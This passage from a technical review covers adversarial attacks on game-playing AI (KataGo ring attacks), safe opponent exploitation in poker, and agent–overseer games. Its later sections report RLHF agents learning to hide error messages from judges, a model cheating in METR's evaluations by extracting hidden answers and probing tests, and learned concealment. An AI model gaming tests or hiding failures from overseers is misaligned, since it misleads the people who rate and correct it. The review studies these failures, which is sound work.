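| Liar's Dice | A2C agent | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

In Leduc, the A2C agent lost only 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium opponent, but ABR won 2.23 chips per game from it, averaged over the two seats. When ABR used a table instead of a network, it found 97% of the random player's exploitability in Liar's Dice and over 99% in Leduc.

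They also compared ABR with LBR against three simple strategies in hold'em. These figures are NashConv in big blinds, the sum over both seats.

| Strategy | True value | Found by LBR | Found by ABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Uniformly random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

LBR does well against the player who always calls because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for that player. Exploiting random play requires planning several actions ahead, which LBR can't do. Timbers and colleagues call the game no-limit in their text but limit in the table's caption. It appears to be limit hold'em, since half of the 2.33 reported for always calling is almost exactly the 1.163 that Johanson and colleagues calculated for that strategy. Always calling would lose about 50 big blinds per hand in the no-limit game that Lisý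 and Bowling used. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how ABR would do in no-limit poker.

ABR takes a lot of computation. Computing an exact best response in Leduc takes 30 microseconds, while ABR takes 150 seconds, five million times as long. The experiments in large games ran for a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI processors. ABR's main advantage is that it works in almost any two-player zero-sum game without expert knowledge. However, it must track the probability of every hidden state, which is impractical in games like Stratego.

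### When a search finds nothing

A win by LBR or ABR shows that the strategy has a real weakness, but a loss may mean either that the strategy is sound or that the search was poor. For example, when both sides used only the four actions of the poker program that did not group hands, LBR lost to it by 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A full best response with the same actions would have won 90 thousandths per hand.

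A learned opponent may also fail if it never wins a game during training, because it then has no successes to learn from. Timbers and colleagues ran ABR against chess agents that they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and chooses moves by search. ABR learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not agents trained for 100,000 steps or more. The researchers believe that ABR never won a game against the stronger agents, but they did not test this explanation.

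Even with search, the best of these agents could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. A strong chess player would therefore have had a good chance of beating an agent in which ABR found no weakness.

More computation may not be enough to find a weakness. If an untrained opponent wins one game in ten million, a run of a million games will probably contain no wins, and every strategy it tries will look equally bad. Training the opponent first against weaker versions of its target can help, because it wins some early games and can learn from them. This approach led to the best-known discovery of a weakness in a superhuman program.

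### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. Go has no hidden information, so players have no reason to bluff, and perfect play requires no randomness.

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, it uses one network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and improves on the suggestions by search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it. Each opponent, called an adversarial policy, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early versions of KataGo without search and moved on to later versions and more search.

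The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It used 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. ABR had found a similar trick against an AlphaZero-style Go agent. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

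They trained a second adversary against the modified program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also beats the original KataGo, as the table shows. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and a few thousand visits per move make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
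|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, given the small number of games. Still, KataGo remained vulnerable even when it searched for over an hour per move.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, so the results are intransitive, like those of the three Kuhn players in the previous section. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary itself, without further training, won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs.

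### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits. After more training, however, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

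Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried their own defence, which had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The table shows the results of new attacks against both defences.

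| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |

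In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture. This attack took 6% as much computation as training its target, and the newly trained ring attack in the last row took less than 5%.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries, and beating it at high search budgets took more computation than before. But it learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, whereas human players find the variations about equally easy to defend against.

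A third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at a professional level, but ring attacks still beat it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions, but they did not test this explanation directly. By mid-2024, none of the three defences had withstood newly trained attackers.

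### What the Go results say about games with hidden information

In games that the adversary won, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search improved these estimates, but the search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so it can repeat the network's mistake until the capture is close enough for the search to reach. A learned value function can therefore be accurate in ordinary games and wrong with high confidence in positions that an opponent can bring about on purpose. Programs for poker and Stratego also rely on learned values, and hidden information does not prevent this kind of error.

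The attack doesn't show how often those programs make such errors or how much they would lose as a result. KataGo misjudged a position that has one correct value. A poker strategy can be exploitable without any such mistake if it bluffs or calls at the wrong rate. KataGo's training also lacked the safeguards that equilibrium-finding methods use. Wang and colleagues suggest that CFR, the regularised training used for Stratego, or training against a population of opponents might produce more robust programs, but they tested none of these.

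Hidden information also makes an attacker's task harder. Against KataGo, the adversary could enter the current position into KataGo's network and see the likely replies. A poker program's reply depends on cards the attacker can't see, so LBR and ABR have to query its strategy for every hand it might hold and weight the answers by the probability of each hand. Stratego has far too many possible arrangements of pieces for this, so an attacker would have to rely on approximate beliefs or learn from the results of complete games.

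## What does it cost to exploit a weak opponent?

The attackers in the previous section played against fixed strategies. Local best response, for example, could deviate freely from equilibrium because the poker programs it tested would never adapt to it. In an ordinary match, the opponent can adapt, so a player who deviates from equilibrium to exploit a weakness becomes exploitable too.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing each action a third of the time is safe but earns nothing on average. Always playing Paper is the best response and earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. It is also exploitable for 1, because an opponent who switches to Scissors wins every game.

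A simple compromise is to play Paper in a proportion *m* of games and the equilibrium in the rest. This earns 0.25*m* and is exploitable for *m*, four times the gain. A player can do better by choosing Rock a third of the time and Paper two-thirds. This earns 1/6 and is exploitable for 1/3. The simple compromise needs *m* = 2/3 to earn as much, which makes it exploitable for 2/3. It does worse because it still sometimes plays Scissors, which loses to Rock, the opponent's most frequent action.

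### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced a general way to find such compromises in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). Their restricted Nash response has four steps:

1. Build a model of the opponent from past play.
2. Choose a probability *p* that expresses how far to trust the model.
3. Create a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. The player can't tell which is happening.
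4. Solve the modified game with CFR or another method, and use the player's part of the solution.

A free opponent will exploit the player as much as possible, so the solution maximises:

*p* × *gain against the model* − (1 − *p*) × *exploitability*

Both quantities are relative to the value of the original game. No strategy with the same or lower exploitability can gain more against the model, because it would have scored higher in the modified game. In the example above, the method gives three different responses:

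| Trust in the model, *p* | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

A player can often get the first part of the gain with little added exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed restricted responses to a Leduc opponent who called too often. With *p* = 0.5, the restricted response gained 46% as much as the best response and was only 6% as exploitable.

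A single value of *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) developed the data-biased response, which sets *p* separately at each information set. The program can then rely on the model at decisions it has often observed and prepare for a free opponent elsewhere. They report that the method performs well in limit hold'em, even with very little data.

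### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted responses accept some risk of doing worse than equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm studied how to exploit an opponent without that risk in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). The player keeps a running balance of what the opponent has given away:

1. The balance starts at zero.
2. Before each game, the player considers only strategies whose exploitability is no more than the balance, and picks the one that earns the most against the model.
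3. After the game, the player adds that strategy's expected winnings against the opponent's actual play to the balance, and subtracts the value of the game.

The balance can't fall below zero, because no strategy loses more than its exploitability. The player therefore expects to win at least as much over the whole match as equilibrium play guarantees. The player has to calculate the balance from expected winnings, because actual winnings depend on luck as well as on the opponent's mistakes.

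In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns zero against every action, so the balance never rises and safe exploitation is impossible. If the opponent can also forfeit and lose 1, each forfeit against equilibrium play adds 1 to the balance. After one forfeit, the player can safely play Paper for one game, or play the compromise that is exploitable for 1/3 for three games.

The method therefore works only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose against equilibrium play and the player can verify them. A Kuhn poker player who calls a bet with the Jack makes such a mistake, and the showdown reveals it. Folding the King is also a mistake, but the card stays hidden, so a cautious player can't add anything to the balance. Folding every Queen to a bet, however, loses nothing against equilibrium play.

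### A weakness that costs nothing to fake

This also lets a player set some traps without an expected loss. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player can pretend to always fold the Queen while the first player follows the equilibrium. If the first player switches to the best response, betting every Jack and passing every King, they gain 1/6 of an ante per hand over equilibrium for as long as the pretence lasts. Once the second player begins to call with every Queen, the first player's average result falls to −7/18, which is 1/3 worse than at equilibrium. On average, the second player therefore recovers the losses from two hands of pretence in one hand of calling.

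To test whether a player can exploit others safely, researchers would need to measure its exploitability after it has adapted to a weak opponent. They would also need to test it against opponents who change their play in response. The papers that introduced StratFormer and AlphaExploitem, two learned players from 2026, report neither test.

### StratFormer and AlphaExploitem

StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, is a transformer network that reads the decisions of both players in Leduc. It also receives running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises. In the first stage of training, StratFormer plays the equilibrium strategy and learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, it learns to imitate a blend of the equilibrium and the best response to each training opponent. The weight on the equilibrium is:

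λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε / 0.40)

Here ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. StratFormer therefore learns a pure best response to any opponent whose ε is 0.40 or more.

The 12 test opponents were new to StratFormer, but Caen and colleagues created them the same way as the 50 training opponents, by shifting the probabilities in the equilibrium strategy. On average, StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. However, 65% of the total gain came from one opponent that raised far too often, and the average gain against the other eleven was only 0.041. Against an opponent that called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy. The researchers suggest that it bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folds.

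Seven of the gains are statistically significant according to the paper's margins of error, but those margins come from only three trials per opponent. Correcting for the small number of trials makes the margins about 2.2 times as wide and leaves five significant gains.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) used PPO to train a network to use a complete record of earlier hands against the same opponent. During training, it played against past versions of itself and hand-written weak players, such as one who never folds. The researchers then tested it against other hand-written players, seven in Kuhn poker and twelve in Leduc. The table shows average winnings in chips per hand. The last row averages the paper's figures for the individual opponents.

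| Strategy | Leduc, training opponents | Leduc, new opponents | Kuhn, training opponents | Kuhn, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won 72% of what a best response would have won against the opponents it trained on, and 60% against new ones. What it learned transferred less well in Kuhn poker, where its share fell from 94% to about half.

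Neither paper measured the exploitability of its own player. Both tested safety by matching the player against an equilibrium strategy. StratFormer lost 0.05 big blinds per hand, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc. These results are weak evidence of how either player would handle a trap, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish a player for bluffing or calling at the wrong rate. An adaptive player may also play cautiously after watching an equilibrium opponent and recklessly after watching a weak one.

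None of the test opponents reacted to the learned player. One of AlphaExploitem's opponents in Kuhn poker switched styles every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. Caen and colleagues leave the study of opponents who change strategy for future work.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), calculates the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. In an 800-hand Leduc match, it works as follows:

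1. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, such as facing a bet with a pair, and counts the actions in each.
2. At six points in the match, it looks for actions whose frequency differs from the equilibrium by more than 0.10. It uses confidence sequences to allow for the repeated checks.
3. It builds a model from the smallest deviations consistent with the data, and computes restricted responses for several values of *p*.
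4. It calculates each response's exact exploitability in the full game and uses only responses within a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

The last step doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a wrong model can reduce the player's winnings but can't push the expected loss above the budget. Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two isolated blunders, and half made small deviations throughout. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play near the end of the match and the highest exploitability of any strategy used, both in chips per hand.

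| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response only after test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | not calculated |

Li and Huang emphasise that CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the last method. Fixing *p* at 0.5 is a stronger comparison, since it achieved 92% of CS-RNR's gain and stayed within the budget, though nothing guarantees that it would do so against other opponents. In a smaller test with *p* fixed at 0.7, exploitability reached 0.248.

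CS-RNR gained only 18% as much as a best response with full knowledge would have, partly because small deviations take a long time to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that distinguishing a frequency of 0.28 from an equilibrium rate of 0.10 takes around a thousand observations, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 per group. In a separate test of the 12 opponents with small deviations, the method acted against one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing in 800 hands from three opponents with serious but rare blunders, although a best response would have gained at least 1.3 chips per hand.

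In another test, the opponent set a trap by first showing a large weakness, then switching to a best response once CS-RNR had adapted. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. Every loss in 36,000 test hands across three games stayed within the calculated limit, apart from a small allowance for solver error. That limit follows mathematically from an exact best response, so the test mainly checks that the software works.

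The budget applies to each hand separately, so the guarantee still permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas safe exploitation would permit none. CS-RNR also has to compute exact best responses, which is feasible only in small games. In no-limit hold'em, local best response and similar searches give only lower bounds on exploitability, but a safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

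### SafeAdapt-Poker

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a player can depart from a fixed, near-equilibrium strategy over a whole session. Each departure uses up part of a KL-divergence budget that never refills. One learned model estimates the risk of each departure, and another estimates whether the remaining budget would be more valuable later. The program also compares the opponent's recent actions with older ones and returns to the fixed strategy if they differ too much.

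The table shows some of their results in Leduc against opponents not used in training. The gains and losses are relative to the fixed strategy. Recovery is the number of hands the player needed to start outperforming the fixed strategy again after the opponent changed style.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Exploitability | Recovery (hands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
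| Fixed strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | |
| Best response to the model | 0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 | 44.6 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 | 28.2 |
| Data-biased response | 0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 | 26.8 |
| StratFormer | 0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 | 17.6 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 | 8.9 |

Hu and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly, but only for strategies frozen at moments chosen in advance. An opponent setting a trap would wait until the player was most exploitable. Their "bait-and-switch" opponent also changes style at a preset hand, whether or not the player has adapted to its first style. SafeAdapt-Poker recovered from this switch in 11.9 hands, compared with 27.4 for StratFormer, but Li and Huang's trap is a harder test because the opponent switches to a best response.

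In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, local best response won 34 thousandths of a big blind per hand from SafeAdapt-Poker and 43 from the fixed strategy. These winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't show that adapting made the strategy less exploitable.

The KL budget provides only a weak guarantee. Hu and colleagues prove that the player's expected result differs from the fixed strategy's by at most *U*√(2*B*), where *U* is the largest possible win or loss and *B* is the budget. A Leduc player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand. Even with a budget of 0.01, the smallest nonzero value they list, the bound allows an average loss of 1.8 chips per hand, more than the player would lose by folding every hand.

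It is also unclear how much the learned adjustments contribute. In a small diagnostic run of 840 hands, the trained adjustment changed the player's winnings in only 2 of 96 comparisons. Hu and colleagues treat that run as descriptive and keep it separate from their main results. Other researchers would need to reproduce those main results to settle the question.

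## What follows for agents that know more than their overseers?

An AI agent often knows things unknown to its overseer, the person or system that judges, rewards or can stop it. For example, a coding agent sees the output of every command it runs, while its user may read only a short log. The agent and overseer are then in an imperfect-information game. Most of the guarantees in the previous sections depend on the players having opposed interests, as in poker, but an agent and its overseer usually share at least some aims.

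### Equilibrium without opposed interests

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy does not limit how much a player can lose, even if both players want the same thing.

Suppose an agent checks programs for a user, and half of the programs are safe. The agent and the user each get 1 if the user runs a safe program, −2 if the user runs an unsafe one, and 0 if the user doesn't run the program. The agent can only show a green or a red light. In one equilibrium green means safe, and in another red means safe. Both equilibria give each player an average of 0.5 per program. But if the agent follows the first and the user follows the second, the user runs only the unsafe programs, and each player loses an average of 1 per program. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the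 other.

The user can still get a guarantee by treating the agent as an opponent, which here means never running a program. That earns 0 whatever the lights show, but it gives up the 0.5 that cooperation would earn.

Additional players cause the same difficulty. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are evenly spaced in equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. Suppose three players each work out an equilibrium alone. The first chooses 0° from the equilibrium at 0°, 120° and 240°, the second chooses 210° from the one at 90°, 210° and 330°, and the third chooses 60° from the one at 60°, 180° and 300°. The first and third end up only 60° apart.

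Equilibria are also harder to compute in these games. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a dummy player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. CFR still keeps regrets low in any finite game, but its average strategies need not approach an equilibrium.

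### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em, where none of the two-player guarantees apply. They wanted a program that consistently beats strong human players, and did not aim for any particular game-theoretic solution. They computed its blueprint with a sampled form of CFR in eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144 in rented computing time.

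Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after an AIVAT correction, in 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played against a single professional and won an average of 32 thousandths, with a standard error of 15. Both results are significant under the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used, but the first would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold under a two-sided test.

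Pluribus shows that self-play and search can produce very strong play without a theoretical guarantee. Its matches don't show how well it would play against colluding opponents. In the matches between one human and five copies of Pluribus, the copies couldn't collude against the human, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are. Poker players also have no common goal, so these results give little information about an agent and an overseer who share one.

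### Training against a fixed judge

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. As long as the reward model doesn't change, the language model is being trained to find a best response to one fixed strategy, like the trained opponents that found weaknesses in poker and Go programs. If the reward model overrates certain outputs, successful training will tend to find them, even if they are rare in ordinary data.

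Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge who sees only part of what the agent did and has to guess the rest. Their judge compares two courses of events by how valuable each appears to be, and prefers the first with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*apparent value of the first* − *apparent value of the second*)))

A larger β means the judge chooses the better-looking option more consistently. Let *J* be the average true value of an agent's policy and *J*_obs its average apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF rates policies by *J*_obs instead of *J* if the same events always produce the same observations.

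In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user has to discover it later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the judge assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure and 1 − *h* to a skipped installation, so an empty log appears to be worth −5*h*.

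| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value, *h* = 0.2 | Apparent value, *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |

Training favours hiding errors unless *h* is above 0.8. A judge who suspects that three out of four empty logs hide a failure would still reward the agent for hiding errors.

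The value of an empty log, like that of a bet in Kuhn poker, depends on the strategy of the player who produced it. If the agent always hides errors, every empty log is a hidden failure. A judge who knew this would set *h* to 1 and correctly rate the policy at 0.5. Lang and colleagues note that *J*_obs would equal *J* for a judge who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but they consider such a judge unrealistic. The judge's mistake comes from holding a belief fixed while the agent's strategy changes, as in unsafe subgame solving.

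Retraining the judge as the agent changes could help, but it may not be enough. Once the agent has returned to normal logging, empty logs disappear from the new data. A judge trained only on recent data would then have no examples to keep *h* high, and the agent could start hiding errors again. The proofs about cycling in self-play don't establish whether such cycling is common in practice, because they cover players with opposed interests.

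### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues divide the judge's mistakes into two quantities. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the judge overrates what happened, counting cases of underrating as zero. The underestimation error is the reverse. It follows that:

*J*_obs − *J* = *overestimation error* − *underestimation error*

They then define two kinds of failure, each relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

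- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher *J*_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the agent's policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower *J*.

Suppose RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one. The preferred policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that at least one of the two failures always occurs in such a case. In the example with *h* = 0.2, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2, which is deceptive inflation.

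Overjustification is less intuitive, because it gives the judge more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work. This leaves the adviser better informed but makes the hour less useful, because there is no time to plan the next steps.

Their software example is an installer that prints nothing when it succeeds. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time and a quiet success is worth 6. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which lowers the value of a success to 5 because the user dislikes reading the long log. A visible failure is again worth −4, and skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log is empty, the judge believes with probability *d* that the installation succeeded and with probability 1 − *d* that the agent skipped it.

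| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value, *d* = 0.5 | Apparent value, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Install with detailed logging | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The agent learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want if the judge is distrustful, and to do nothing if the judge is trusting. The default setting is the best, but it doesn't look best at any value of *d*, because skipping also produces an empty log and never produces an error.

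A developer could try to correct for this by modelling what the judge sees and believes, but Lang and colleagues prove that even a perfect model may leave some values undetermined. In the first example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge considers both cases equally likely, the developer can learn only their average value from the feedback. The judge would make the same comparisons if both cases had a value of 6 or if success had a value of 0 without suppression and 12 with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to suppress errors.

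Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four versions of these examples, using a simulated judge. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while the corrected method chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that the feedback would not determine the answer in that case.

The results about *J*_obs and the two failures are theorems, but the experiments only check the theory in tiny decision problems. Real judges may also be less consistent than the formula assumes. Lang and colleagues call their model optimistic for this reason and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which training language models on feedback from evaluators with partial information or limited time led to deceptive behaviour.

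The comparison with exploitability is also limited, because in poker any gain from exploiting an opponent is the opponent's loss, whereas an agent that best responds to a judge who sees everything that matters does what the user wants. A judge's weaknesses matter only where apparent and true value differ, so the useful measurement is how much true value the user loses when an agent maximises the judge's score. In the two examples, the user loses 0.5 when the agent hides errors, 0.9 when it produces long logs and 5 when it skips the installation.

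### What an average score leaves out

Developers often summarise an agent's abilities and reliability with average scores on test tasks. Like match results, these scores depend on what the agent faced. If an agent completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks of the same kind is below 0.3%. This bound does not apply to tasks selected to make the agent fail, or to situations where the agent can tell that nobody will check its work.

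The average may still be the right measure for a tool that handles ordinary requests that don't come from an opponent. It becomes less informative when somebody has a reason to look for the exceptions. Brown and Sandholm report that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top human players, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

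An agent can also exploit the test itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In some attempts the model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

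| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The first treatment is METR's standard method, but it may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives credit for abilities that the tasks were not meant to measure. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

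The detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect this rate. All three estimates describe average success on a fixed set of tasks, so even perfect scoring would not make them worst-case measures.

### Bluffing learned from reward

In Stratego, an opponent who can't see a piece's rank may retreat from a weak piece that advances as if it were strong. Perolat and colleagues examined bluffing, among other abilities, in DeepNash. DeepNash learned entirely from self-play, so it could not have copied bluffing from people. Bluffing emerged because it helped DeepNash win, as it can in Kuhn poker.

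Stratego's rules allow bluffing and both players expect it, so DeepNash's bluffing isn't evidence that it is dishonest. A program that never bluffed would play badly. In other settings too, concealment can develop without anyone asking for it or rewarding it directly. This can happen when an agent has private information, someone else acts on a guess about that information, and the agent's reward depends on what they do. An agent whose judge reads only a log meets these conditions. DeepNash's play doesn't show how often training would produce concealment in such an agent, since an agent that shares its user's aims often benefits from revealing what it knows.

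Learned concealment would also make safety tests harder to interpret. METR considered it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. It added that much less visible misbehaviour in a future model could be concerning, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who finds nothing then can't tell whether the model behaved well or hid its misbehaviour. METR says that a traditional test before release can't determine this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

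### Hiding information for the user's benefit

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent that fully shares a human's aims would ever hide information. In an assistance game, the agent and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows exactly what determines it. The agent interferes with observations if its action leaves the human with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects would have.

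In one example, the agent installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. If the agent turns on logging first, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. The agent does best by revealing errors because its payoff depends on what the user actually gets, not on a judge's impression.

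Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which it never interferes. An agent with private information may need to interfere to get the best result. Suppose a user sees a list of three versions of a program, only one of which works with the user's other software. The agent knows which one, but it can only remove versions from the list. With the full list, the user picks the right version a third of the time. If the agent removes the two incompatible versions, the user always picks the right one.

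Each removal hides something, but the agent's overall strategy is informative. A user who knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in any assistance game, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference in this broader sense. They also prove that an agent that can send unlimited messages without penalty never needs to hide anything to share what it knows. In practice, messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

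Two other reasons for interference come from how people make decisions:

- **Learning preferences.** Suppose a user cares greatly whether a computer has a fast graphics processor and only slightly about the brand of its main processor. If both machines on offer lack a graphics processor, the user's choice reveals only the minor preference. An agent that misdescribes one of the machines can learn the preference that matters for later decisions.
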